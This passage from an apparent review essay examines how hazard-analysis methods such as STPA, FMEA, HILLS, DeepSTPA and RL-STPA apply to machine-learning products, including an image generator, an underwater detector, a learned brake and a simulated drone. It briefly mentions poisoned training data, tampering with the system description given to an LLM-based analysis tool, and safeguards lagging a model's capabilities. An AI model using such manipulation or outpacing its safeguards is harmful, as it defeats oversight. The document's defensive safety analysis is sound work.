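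FMEA and STPA identify related weaknesses here. The prompt filter's detection score indicates that the product team would struggle to notice a failure, and the control diagram suggests that another team may already have better evidence. But the diagram, including its missing feedback, is assumed. A real company may already share its filter records, and an employee could quickly confirm whether it does.

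In the follow-up, Rismani and colleagues suggest reasons why a filter might have the wrong threshold, none of which better classifiers would fix. The responsible ML team might reuse a threshold from a product with different users because it has no time to choose a new one, nobody knows who is in charge of the threshold, or the team lacks the technical knowledge to change a filter built into the product.

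### A filmmaker and a client

In the third stage, a filmmaker making a video for a client uses the product to generate pictures for a storyboard, a series of images that shows what the video will look like. For the FMEA, Rismani and colleagues mapped seven steps from the first ideas to the final storyboard, then examined three of them: entering prompts, generating images and selecting images. They identified 11 failure modes, including being unable to use one's native language, getting no suitable images, and selecting an image that could harm a particular audience.

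The STPA hazards are that the artist cannot create a video, that the video does not meet the client's requirements, and that it spreads false and harmful information. The analysis covers three control actions: the client gives requirements, the filmmaker enters prompts, and the finished video sends a message to the viewer. In one of the nine unsafe control actions, the client gives the requirements later than expected. In another, the filmmaker stops trying after the first few prompts produce disappointing pictures.

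The client's part in the work also appears only in the STPA. The filmmaker's seven steps include sharing the storyboard with the client and using the client's comments, but the team left out both when it narrowed the FMEA to three steps, so the FMEA could not have found a problem there.

This is the weakest of the three STPAs. It treats the finished video as a controller, although a video cannot make decisions or receive feedback. The filmmaker who publishes it would be a better choice. The tables also link some unsafe control actions to a fourth hazard, which the study never defines. They link a video that spreads misinformation only to this undefined hazard, and they link a filmmaker whose prompts are blocked to the spread of false information. The columns probably come from an earlier list of hazards, and an engineer would have to correct them before deriving any requirements.

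Rismani and colleagues explain in the follow-up that they limited this stage to one kind of use because people can use an image generator for almost anything. A boundary around "use of the demo" would be too vague to show which hazards anyone can control. For a particular video, the filmmaker chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish, and filters can block some of the images.

### FMEA and STPA side by side

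The comparison is fairly even, since Rismani spent about the same time on each method and had the same information for both. But Rismani brought knowledge from the first analysis to the second, and the study does not report which method came first. Finding the language problem with one method would have made it easy to find with the other, so its appearance in both analyses is not independent confirmation.

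Findings that appear in only one analysis are more informative than those that appear in both. Only the STPA identified the late requirements, the missing filter feedback and the problems with the client. The FMEA alone covered the final image filter and mentioned people harmed by sexual images. Much of this difference comes from which steps, control actions and losses the analysts chose, but STPA does seem better at revealing problems between teams, because its first diagram shows who gives instructions to whom.

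Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process, such as data filtering, could carry out its FMEA, while STPA needs someone with an overview of the whole product. They would start STPA earlier, because relationships between parts of a system are often harder to change than the parts themselves. In the follow-up, they say the comparison showed STPA was more structured and also covered hazards arising from how a company organises its work. The 2023 results support the claim about company organisation better than the claim about structure, since the FMEA also worked systematically through a list of steps.

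### The strength of the evidence

The team calls the study a proof of concept and says it did not conduct a full analysis with either method. Four authors had used these methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analyses. This weakens the claim that applying the methods at several stages "created dialogue between siloed teams", because the study describes no meeting between such teams.

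Readers can check only part of the results. The published tables give two of the 22 unsafe control actions for the training data. The appendix appears intended to give the full list, but instead prints eight of the 16 from the second stage twice, under different headings. All nine from the third stage appear. The study also mentions corresponding safety requirements but does not print them, so it is hard to judge whether the analysis would lead to a better product.

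Rismani and colleagues judged whether a finding was new by comparing it with academic literature and media reports. This works reasonably well for the language filter, because researchers outside a company can study such filters, but less well for late requirements. They point out that companies usually keep their internal processes confidential, so a problem can be absent from the literature even if everyone on both teams knows about it.

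The findings could also have come from the interviews, in which the team asked developers whom they worked with, who made the decisions and how they communicated. An interviewee might have complained about late requirements before Rismani drew the first diagram. STPA would still have helped to record the complaint and link it to hazards, but it would not have discovered the problem. The study does not record which findings came from the interviews and which came from applying the method.

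### Leaving the model closed

The analyses required no details of how the image generator works. Rismani and colleagues regard this as a strength, because people responsible for social and ethical risks often know little about the models in their products. In the follow-up, the researchers add that developers control the data and the design but not what a model learns from them. The people they consulted had little insight into the models' internal representations. The researchers therefore drew the system boundaries around the development and use of the model, where people could act on the results.

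This approach is well suited to problems between teams, such as late requirements, which cause the same trouble whatever the generator's architecture. A company that pays to use another company's model often has no choice but to use this approach, because it can only send prompts and receive images.

It is less suited to explaining unsafe or poor images. In one unsafe control action, the product team does not set the generator's design parameters, and the context given is that the parameters lead to poor images that do not match the prompts. This only repeats the hazard. To give a useful context, an analyst would have to know which settings and prompts produce poor images.

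Suppose the prompt filter and the image filter each miss 5% of unsafe cases. If they fail independently, only 0.25% get past both. If both overlook the same kind of content, up to 5% get through. The diagram does not show which is the case. The generator can also produce a sexual image from a harmless prompt because of associations in the training data. The image filter is then the only safeguard.

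An engineer could learn much of this without inspecting the model's internals, by entering thousands of prompts, having people label the pictures and measuring what each filter misses. The study includes no such tests. This is probably a larger gap than the inability to inspect the model, because an analyst could use the measurements to decide which unsafe control actions matter most, even without knowing why the generator produced a particular picture.

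Some questions depend on the model's internals, such as whether it can still produce a concept that developers have tried to remove. Rismani and colleagues list the omission of the model's architecture among the study's main limitations. They found it difficult to divide such a model into components or represent it as a control structure, and said they were still working on this.

### Later work on generative products

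*From Silos to Systems* is the most direct successor. It draws on the image generator and two medical cases, a warning system for infections in premature babies and an insulin controller, to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Under PHASE, a component can be a controller in one setting and a source of feedback in another. For example, an alarm is feedback if a doctor may ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires the doctor to act on it. This distinction would also have helped in analysing the opioid score.

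PHASE also adds scenarios in which a model changes faster than its safeguards, as when developers retrain an image generator but leave the old filter thresholds in place. The *STPA Handbook* already covers control algorithms that become inadequate as conditions change, so Rismani and colleagues overstate the difference when they call this kind of scenario unique to AI. A problem more specific to AI is that a single update can change a product's capabilities in many ways at once, some of them unknown to the developers.

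*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a constraint for this situation, which is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do. For the image generator, this could mean that the product team must not release a retrained version until someone has tested the filters on its pictures. Applying the constraint again requires measuring the model's capabilities.

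Graduate students tested PHASE, and their feedback was used to improve the instructions. The guideline acknowledges that the results depend on the analyst's views, and recommends that several analysts compare their lists of hazards. The published case studies do not include such a comparison. The 2023 analysis and the follow-up link the same hazard, a training dataset with harmful content, to different losses. Both list accessibility and reputation, but the third loss is quality in the 2023 analysis and diversity in the follow-up. Rismani led both analyses, so the difference does not come from a change of analyst.

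Other researchers have applied STPA to products built on large language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses an application in which language models call other software. It treats a change that data scientists make to those models as one of the control actions, and applies STPA's standard questions to it. Model updates are therefore part of the control structure, whereas an analyst who studied only the finished product might treat the model as fixed. The researchers also used language models to suggest answers, which practitioners could then review.

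A language model can be the object of an STPA or a tool for carrying one out. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses one to help engineers write unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. This could reduce the 10 to 12 hours that Rismani spent on each analysis, but the engineer would still need to know whether a suggested scenario fits the real product.

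*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. The controllers include the language model, software that validates its output, an "export gate" that controls the release of reports, and an on-call engineer. In one hazard, the tool emails a report that still contains validation errors. In another, someone steers the analysis by tampering with the description of the system under study. The tool might also fail to log a request to the model, or attribute two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model. These hazards come from the software around the language model, so an analyst can find them without knowing how the model works inside, as Rismani did with the late requirements.

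## Extending the analysis to training and to the inside of the network

Rismani's team covered the people who prepared the image generator's data in its analysis but did not examine the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, argued in 2023 that analysts should examine both how developers make a learned component and what happens inside it. When an ordinary program misbehaves, engineers can often find the cause by studying how it ran, because they know its specification and can read its code. But a trained detector may miss an obstacle because someone labelled the training images wrongly or chose an unsuitable design, and a record of the failed journey would not show either mistake.

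The group also thought that analysts' diagrams were too coarse. In every study they surveyed, the smallest box was a whole software component. They wanted to diagram the layers of the network, the successive stages of calculation that turn an image into a list of objects, because a fault traced to one layer might be fixed more precisely.

### Thirty-one studies, few of them about learning

Qi and colleagues surveyed earlier work by searching titles and abstracts for "STPA" or "STAMP" together with a term such as "machine learning", "robots" or "vehicle". They found 144 papers and kept 59 after removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing. They then removed duplicates and papers that did not treat STPA and learning as a single topic, which left 31. Of these, 28 date from 2015 to 2022.

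After road vehicles, the studies most often examined robots and ships. All of them dealt with safety, and a few also covered security or privacy. Seventeen of the 31 changed STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault trees or a technique for estimating human error. That count depends on what qualifies as a change. The table lists STPA-Priv as a modification for a study of a smart television, but lists none for a study that applied the same extension to a children's glucose meter a year later.

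The list is much broader than the survey's title suggests. One paper presents a software tool for doing STPA. Others concern the trolley of an automatic crane, and the people who operate an emergency shutdown while one ship refuels another with liquefied gas. A paper could match the second half of the search with the word "vehicle" alone, and the later screening evidently did not remove every paper without a learned component. The survey's text also lists 13 papers on road vehicles while its table has 11, because the text includes the crane and an underwater vehicle.

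Three papers on the list, including the glucose meter study, do not appear to analyse a learned component, which suggests that little of this work was about learning. Sharma and colleagues justified using STPA by the complexity of the software in autonomous vehicles and assumed that perception worked, though the brake in their study would probably depend on a learned component in a real car. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018), in *Integrating Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA Method*, set out to align two kinds of engineering process, and their abstract does not mention machine learning.

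The survey's first version, posted in February 2023, omits some closer matches, including Acar Celik's STPA of a machine-learning perception component and Jatho's study of the opioid score. It also leaves out an analysis by Hobbs and colleagues of a neural network controller with run-time assurance, a separate safeguard that can override the network's commands. The search terms did not include "neural network" or STPA's full name, which may explain some of these gaps. The survey is a reasonable guide to STPA for autonomous machines, but 31 is not a good estimate of how many researchers had applied the method to machine learning.

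### Two studies of development

The survey's central finding is that only two of the 31 studies modelled a system's development as well as its operation. Even that count may be too high if development must include training.

One of the two, by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, combines STPA with the Six-Step Model to keep safety and security work consistent throughout an autonomous vehicle's life, in line with ISO 26262 and SAE J3061, a guide to vehicle cybersecurity. It also takes account of the level of driving automation, which ISO 26262 does not. Because the process follows the life of the vehicle, a carmaker could apply it faithfully without asking who labelled the detector's training images.

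The other, a 2020 paper by Tomoko Kaneko and colleagues, introduced an extension called STAMP S&S. *A five-layer model for the analysis of complex socio-technical systems* (Kaneko and Yoshioka, 2020) describes it in more detail. STAMP S&S changes "Accident" in STAMP's name to "Architecture" and divides the control structure into five layers: society, stakeholders, services, systems and software. Each layer contains those below it. The analyst picks a goal, finds what would help or hinder it, and writes the resulting requirements into specifications and standards.

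In this model, artificial intelligence is one entry in the software layer, beside operating systems and data. Kaneko and Yoshioka give no worked example and do not model training separately. They also treat the arrows in the diagram as connections, not strictly as control. This makes the diagram easier to extend to a whole society but less useful for answering STPA's main question of who can keep a hazard from occurring.

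Outside the survey's list, Jatho's team had already analysed developers' decisions, and Rismani and colleagues used unaltered STPA on the processing of training data. Analysts could therefore study development without a new method, by including the developers in the system under analysis and asking the usual questions about what they do. An extended method is easier to justify if it helps an analyst connect a particular decision in training to a particular error in use.

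### Three levels and some new prompts

The Liverpool group first tried to make that connection by adapting HAZOP and its prompts. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents their version, HILLS, and applies it to an underwater robot that uses a camera and a trained object detector to find a dock by itself.

HILLS has three levels. At the system level, "no action" by the robot can lead to an erratic path, perhaps because the camera has stopped sending data. A remedy is to add acoustic guidance. At the level of the machine-learning lifecycle, "wrong label" can lead to poor accuracy. The third level is the inside of the network, where an unsuitable setting can make a layer lose information from the picture. The analyst examines each layer separately if the network has up to five, and groups the layers into blocks if it has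 more. The group calls problems at the lower two levels "latent hazards", because a bad label cannot damage a robot until the robot acts on its effects.

The group added prompts for data and settings, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". "Perturbed" refers to deliberate interference, such as an attacker adding misleading images to the training data. The same table therefore covers both security threats and ordinary mistakes, which is useful because either could cause the robot to hit the dock.

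Linking the levels proved difficult. The group suggested looking for the same prompt at different levels, so that "no localisation" might help to explain "no action". They acknowledged that this works only in the ideal case, because experts choose prompts subjectively and may use different words for the same cause. They also sketched a Bayesian network, a diagram that combines the probabilities of linked events, but its figures were illustrative and real ones would have to come from experts.

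The most practical idea in HILLS is that an analyst can stop before looking inside the network if the other levels already deal with every hazard found, because HILLS assumes that remedies are easier at the higher levels. For example, if a robot keeps its distance whenever its detector is uncertain, the analyst may not need a better explanation of the uncertainty. This rule fails when the detector is confidently wrong, as it might be about an object that was not in its training data.

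### How DeepSTPA works

The 2022 paper described HAZOP as easier to conduct and explain than STPA, which it left for future work. The group's 2023 survey called STPA arguably more effective for complex systems with learned parts, and introduced DeepSTPA to fill the two gaps the group had identified.

DeepSTPA keeps STPA's steps but enlarges the control structure, so the usual diagram of a vehicle in operation becomes one part of a larger diagram. One axis follows the data through preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. The other shows development activities and the functions of the network's layers. Because the same detector appears at several stages, an analyst who finds it inaccurate in the deployed vehicle can trace the detector back through the test results, the trained model and the data.

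The analyst then looks for the four standard types of unsafe control action. Under the second type (giving a hazardous action), DeepSTPA adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", all from HILLS.

The survey's first version again uses an underwater vehicle, a BlueROV2, as its example. The losses are damage to the vehicle and to underwater equipment. The vehicle's detector, YOLOv3, draws boxes around objects, and other software uses the results to plan a path. One unsafe control action is "Data with wrong labels", which the group attributes to human error. The bad labels lead to bad preprocessing, then to low accuracy, and then to problems in the components that rely on the detector. The resulting requirement is a "sanity check for the data label".

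Few developers would dispute that requirement, but it omits the details they would need to carry it out: how many labels to check, which errors matter most and how many are tolerable. Mislabelling a distant fish as seaweed probably matters less than leaving a pipe unlabelled. STPA's losses could be used to rank these errors, since only some of them lead to a collision, but the published example does not use them that way.

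### A threshold inside the detector

The layer-by-layer analysis produces one much more specific finding. A detector like YOLOv3 often draws several boxes around one object. A step called non-max suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and removes others that overlap it too much. Engineers measure overlap by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 units, one shifted sideways by 2, have an overlap of

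80 / (100 + 100 − 80) ≈ 0.67.

The detector removes the weaker box at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps both at 0.7, so the path planner may register two obstacles where there is one. Qi and colleagues identify too high a threshold as a cause of problems and require developers to set a validated value, typically 0.5.

This is a testable requirement, but the published scenario covers only the error that is probably less dangerous. If the threshold is too low, the detector may treat two posts close together as one object and delete the second box, and the vehicle could then steer into a post it had already detected. An analyst would probably find this error by applying STPA's usual questions to the suppression step and asking when removing a box leads to a collision.

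The example also suggests that this kind of analysis is better suited to the rules engineers write than to the layers a network learns. The group suggests that poor training of the suppression layer might be to blame, but in the standard detector this layer is a short, untrained rule with a number that an engineer chooses. In the Tempe crash too, STAMP was most informative about rules that engineers had written. For the convolution layers, which hold most of what the detector has learned, HILLS offers remedies such as using more layers, and DeepSTPA's published requirements include checking the ranges of settings, but neither remedy identifies which objects the vehicle will miss.

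### A brake that learns from rewards

The survey's revised version, from July 2023, replaces the underwater vehicle example with an automatic emergency brake. A deep Q-network, a neural network trained by trial and error, chooses the brake command. During training, a reward function scores the results of the network's actions. The network learns to estimate the total reward it will collect if it takes a particular action now, which is called the action's Q-value. In use, it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

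The analysis traces an unsafe command back to an incomplete reward function. In an invented example, the developers give the network 1 point for every second of progress and take away 100 for hitting another car, but forget to add a penalty for hitting pedestrians. If someone is standing in the road, driving on for ten seconds would earn 10 points, while stopping for five of those seconds would earn only 5, so the network does not brake. If the network also lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, driving on would be worth 10 − 100 = −90 points and the network would brake.

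In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is the same as in Sharma's analysis, no brake command when a collision is imminent, but the loss scenario is new. The network might have perfect information about the pedestrian and still fail to brake, because nothing in its training penalized the collision. As in the chemical reactor, every part would be working as its designers had specified.

This is probably the best argument for extending STPA into training. A reward function is the closest thing such a network has to a written specification, and people can read it. An analyst could check that each listed loss has a term in the reward, much as Jatho's team compared the opioid score's purpose with what they believed the model optimised. The check would take an afternoon and would not require examining the network's internals. It would not be sufficient, because a network trained on few situations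 involving pedestrians may have poor Q-values for them even if the reward is complete.

### Control actions without a controller

DeepSTPA is less convincing where it describes the network's internals in STPA's language. The braking analysis treats a kernel size as a control action. A kernel is the small grid of numbers that a convolution layer slides across an image. Developers fix its size before training, so the size is a design setting rather than a controller's decision. A layer in a finished network only passes its results on, because it has no beliefs about the road and cannot decide to send something else.

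One could keep the term by treating the developer as the controller. The control action would then be "set the kernel size", with test results as feedback, and an analyst could ask whether those results arrive in time and cover the right conditions. Jatho's team treated the selection of features in a similar way. But the analysis would then be about people and their decisions, which ordinary STPA already handles.

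Many of the unsafe control actions also lack a context. The underwater study, for example, lists "Wrong hyperparameter setting and model design" (a hyperparameter is any setting developers choose before training), but does not specify which setting, or when it would lead to a collision. Thomas could analyse his train door with a table of yes-or-no entries because each row described a definite situation. An engineer could not fill in such a table for "wrong" settings, because calling a setting wrong already presupposes that it is unsafe.

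Most of the requirements are therefore general training advice that a developer could get from a textbook. Some may conflict. For example, the underwater study requires the vehicle to compress its camera data to deal with slow transmission. If the compression discards detail, the detector may miss small obstacles, so the remedy for one unsafe control action could cause another. An STPA analyst can catch such conflicts by checking each new requirement against the original hazards.

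### Whether DeepSTPA finds more

The first version of the survey concluded from the underwater example alone that DeepSTPA was more effective than STPA. The revision compares the two methods side by side, taking its STPA baseline from Sun's comparison of methods for emergency braking. But the results are labels, such as "partially" and "comprehensively", for how far each method covers a topic, and the people who designed DeepSTPA chose both the topics and the labels.

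DeepSTPA was also bound to list more causes, because its diagram includes everything in the ordinary one plus the whole of development. An analyst using ordinary STPA would also list more causes if given the extra material and a wider boundary. A fair comparison would give two teams, one using each method, the same documents about a detector's development, with several known faults planted in its data, reward or settings. Counting the faults each team found and the false leads it pursued would indicate whether the new diagram helped.

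The group's case for covering development is sound even without that test. They point out that different people may own the data, train the model, install it in a vehicle and use it, and that data from operation often goes back into training. A mistake can therefore pass between organisations and return, and a control structure is well suited to showing who should have caught it. The case for analysing individual layers rests on the hope that research into explaining networks will show what each layer does, and the published examples do not yet depend on any such explanation.

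### A drone tested in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach three years later. The team, from Michigan Technological University, the company ARiA and a US Army research command, also wanted to analyse networks trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used for the brake. They concluded that nobody could divide such a network into parts with separate functions, so they divided the mission instead.

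The first step, listing losses and hazards, is the same as in STPA. In the second, the analyst replaces the control structure with a sequence of subtasks. The network learns the whole mission at once, but engineers test each subtask separately. They then list unsafe control actions for the subtasks and search for loss scenarios by experiment, adding disturbances such as sensor noise, slow motors, fog or wind. They use the results to limit where the system may operate and to change the reward or the training conditions, then repeat the cycle.

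The demonstration used a simulated drone delivering a package in a forest. The drone had to fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within half a metre of the target. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps and split the mission into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 flights per scenario.

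| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With no wind but three trees instead of one, success fell to 90%. The team examined the flight paths and attributed the failures mainly to one unsafe control action, in which the drone steers around the obstacle by the wrong amount. The measurements offer more than DeepSTPA does, because they show under what conditions the learned controller becomes dangerous and roughly how often. However, the team says it can identify correlations between conditions and failures but has only a limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions.

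The results for the strongest wind are hard to interpret because, at 18 metres per second, it is faster than the drone is allowed to fly. If the speed limit applies to airspeed, no controller could make progress against this wind, and some of the failures would be due to physics rather than bad training. Testing a conventional autopilot under the same conditions would have separated the two causes.

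Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training, but their results do not support this. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. Even in still air, where no flights failed, the results are compatible with a rate as high as about 15%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for pedestrians.

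The drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree in still air, its easiest test. The team did not count this as a failure, because the drone did not crash. But it was a failure when judged by hazards, since coming too close to an obstacle is the first hazard on the team's own list. STPA aims to prevent hazards because something as simple as a gust at the wrong moment could turn one into a loss.

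Testing more conditions would quickly increase the number of flights needed. The method includes eight kinds of disturbance. With five levels of each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, or nearly 8 million flights at 20 per combination. The team proposes to concentrate on the riskiest regions, but someone has to guess where those are. Even the demonstration's two disturbances appear only separately in the published results, which include no flights past three trees in a strong wind.

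RL-STPA drops the control structure, which becomes a problem when the team turns its results into a limit on wind speed. A person or program has to measure the wind, forecast it for the length of the flight, and cancel the delivery or recall the drone if the wind rises. An analyst using standard STPA would include that person or program as a controller and ask what happens if the forecast is late or a customer is pressing for the package. RL-STPA covers only the drone's subtasks, but an analyst could restore the control structure diagram and use the flight tests to describe what is known about one of its boxes.

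The team proposed changes to the drone's training. It added stages with gradually stronger wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not report how the retrained drone performed, so it is unknown whether the analysis made the drone safer.

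## What practitioners said about using STPA

The teams that analysed the opioid score, the image generator and the drone had all chosen to use STPA. A company that builds products on machine learning would have to want to use the method and find people who could. In the summer of 2022, Shalaleh Rismani interviewed 30 practitioners about this for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, published that October.

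### Fifteen minutes with each method

The interviewees came from six companies, most of them large multinationals. They all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, 11 as researchers, nine as advisers, eight as managers and only two as engineers. Rismani first asked how they handled such risks. She then explained STPA for about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and discussed it with them for ten minutes. She did the same for FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and alternated which method came first.

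The team acknowledges that this design yields first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. It can't show whether they could carry out an STPA or would find hazards they now miss. The participants' complaints probably deserve more weight than their praise, because they knew their own companies far better than they knew STPA, and people tend to be polite to a researcher presenting an idea. The team also sought out people who already worked on these risks, so an ordinary software engineer might have been less interested.

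### Reactions to the four steps

The interviewees liked the first step, in which the analyst identifies stakeholders and what they could lose. Social scientists and ethicists among them wanted guidance on whose values to include. Rismani's later analysis of the image generator left out the people shown in its pictures, which suggests that such guidance is needed.

The interviewees had more trouble with the second step, drawing a control structure. They could imagine drawing one for a company's internal processes or for people using a product, but they couldn't tell where either diagram should stop. They asked, for example, how a diagram could represent harm to the environment. One person saw the boundary as a benefit, because it would keep a team from adding possible problems indefinitely. An ethicist warned that loops of control and feedback are crude substitutes for social relationships.

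They also found it hard to draw a control structure for a machine learning model. When discussing FMEA, a research scientist said that a large model's functions are spread across its internal representation, so it has no clear boundaries between parts. Qi and colleagues drew such diagrams a year later and ended up treating a kernel size as a control action. Another research scientist said that colleagues rarely wrote down a model of the entire system in the first place.

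Interviewees liked the four standard questions about control actions in the third step, and some wanted to ask them early, while the answers could still change the design. In the fourth step, interviewees expected to have trouble deciding how far to trace causes, but there wasn't enough time in the interviews to get adequate feedback on loss scenarios. The study therefore offers little evidence about this step, which Hawkins considers the most difficult.

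### Models with no defined use

Several interviewees doubted that either method would work for a model with many applications or none in particular, such as a large language model. The wrong dose of a drug is harmless in a short story but dangerous in a hospital, so an analyst who doesn't know how an answer will be used can't say whether it is hazardous. Rismani's team later dealt with this by studying one filmmaker's use of the image generator. A developer could do the same for its most important customers, but not for every possible use.

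A product manager's main reaction was that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The manager thought companies would need to hire a new type of person and change what they reward in order to use them. Other interviewees said that companies judge product teams by launches, and that some make ethical review optional. They expected STPA to need more preparation than FMEA, because many already knew something like FMEA and because STPA requires more coordination between teams. They wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

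### Unsuitable methods or unwilling companies

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, March 2022), a smaller study, attributed more of the difficulty to the methods. The researchers interviewed eight people for half an hour each: four from industry, three consultants and a university teacher. They concluded that existing hazard analysis could not readily support teams building machine learning products. One interviewee had tried a new method at a company, which liked the thinking but could not fit the work into its schedule. Another said that as soon as a review ended, it had to start again. Analysts also struggled to break a learned system into components when looking for the source of a problem.

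Most of these findings concern hazard analysis in general. The only direct evidence on STPA is a consultant's account of a client that had difficulty training and supporting its staff in the method.

The interviews also suggest that some companies do not want the results of hazard analysis. Interviewees reported formal analysis mainly in regulated industries, and fear of blame had discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards. One company would not pay for specialised software, so its team tracked hazards in spreadsheets. A designer was usually left out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Martelaro and colleagues had trouble finding people willing to talk. They approached 37 people, many through personal connections. Eight agreed, two of whom asked to see the questions first.

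A simpler method would help teams that want to analyse hazards but lack time, but it would do little for companies that prefer not to know about them. Regulation would probably have more effect on those companies.

### Safety experts in the car industry

Car companies must follow safety standards, and both ISO 21448 and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping refer to STPA. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 experts with an average of 12 years' experience in safety. Two of the researchers worked at Volvo Cars. The interviews lasted one to two hours and included training in STPA, so it is unclear how many of the experts had already used it.

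The difficulties practitioners described came from the way carmakers divide work among suppliers, who keep their designs confidential. Neither engineering culture nor learned components was the main theme of their answers.

| What the experts confirmed | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details | 12 |
| A supplier does not receive the definition of the vehicle function | 12 |
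| A supplier has information only about its own part | 11 |
| A supplier's analysis should cover only its own part | 11 |
| A supplier usually lacks the full list of driving scenarios | 8 |

A company that makes a camera-based detector cannot identify the vehicle's hazards or draw the whole control structure, which are STPA's first two steps. Citing the literature, Nouri and colleagues added that STPA's vocabulary does not match the car standards. For example, STPA's "system" is an "item" in ISO 26262. The handbook also offers no way to trace a supplier's findings back to the carmaker's analysis.

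In Nouri and colleagues' remedy, Sub-STPA, the carmaker first analyses the whole vehicle and derives safety requirements. The supplier starts from these requirements instead of from losses and hazards, diagrams only its own part of the system, and then carries out the last two steps as usual. For the camera detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. Nouri and colleagues estimate from the number of elements, not from hours worked, that the full analysis would take about four times the effort.

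The researchers showed the 14 experts both versions without revealing which was the researchers' own, and 11 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. This support is weaker than it seems, because the experts had just confirmed that suppliers lack the information the full version requires. The example was also hypothetical, so nobody had tried Sub-STPA on a real project.

Sub-STPA gives up some of STPA's main advantage, which is finding dangers that arise from interactions between parts of a system. In the Tempe crash, the danger came from the combination of the braking pause, the missing alert and the single operator. A supplier who could see only the detector could not have noticed it, so finding such dangers depends on the carmaker's analysis. Sub-STPA also needs a customer who knows the final product. A general-purpose model has thousands of customers, and none of them can write safety requirements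 for all its uses.

### Hours and training

The complaint that STPA takes too much expert labour conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim that it takes much less work than older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, measured the time directly. They divided 21 students at Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees on three different systems: a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

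| Method | Average time in minutes | Share of safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 116 | 44% |
| FMEA | 94 | 33% |
| Fault trees | 88 | 23% |

The students, who were novices, needed about 23% more time for STPA than for FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements with it, so STPA took slightly less time per requirement.

The shares add up to 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner probably counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. The count also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one. The average time for STPA was close to the two-hour limit, so some students may have run out of time. None of the three systems had a learned component.

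Learning the method well takes far longer than two hours. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which about 20 specialists from five aviation and space organisations learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. They found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed. They recommended that regulators adopt STPA, and thought it could reduce the cost of safety assessments. Thomas helped write the *STPA Handbook*, so this is not an independent evaluation, but it is more informative than a five-minute introduction because the participants did the work themselves.

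Thomas and Van Houdt also write that reading papers and attending workshops is not enough training, and that people have to practise on real projects with an expert. They say a project should include a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. Experienced practitioners often found changing their mindset the hardest part. Even at the FAA, staff did not yet have enough experience to judge a safety case based on STPA.

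*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* allows only a few weeks for learning the method, but the task it proposes is smaller. It recommends that an AI company assign one or two people to a single threat, find out what resources the analysis takes and what it delivers, and reuse parts of it later. Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each image generator analysis, which also suggests that a partial STPA doesn't take long for someone who knows the method, so a lack of experienced people is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of time.

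### Help from a language model

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that language models can do much of the laborious work in STPA while people make the important decisions. They want developers to use STPA routinely on everyday products, even ones that look harmless.

The researchers' example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, modelled on a real one inside ChatGPT. It consists of a language model, written instructions and a connection to a trail database. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the people and organisations the assistant might affect, what each could lose, and which hazards could lead to each loss. GPT-4o produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers then supervised the model as it merged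 the hazards into 50.

The model next generated 10 to 15 proposed safeguards per hazard. The researchers pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, no central place to monitor the assistant, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They drew a control structure and analysed one control action, in which data scientists change the language model or its instructions. They found that their monitoring plan was naive, because nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard or keep responding after many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones, and a person who checks with the operator every month.

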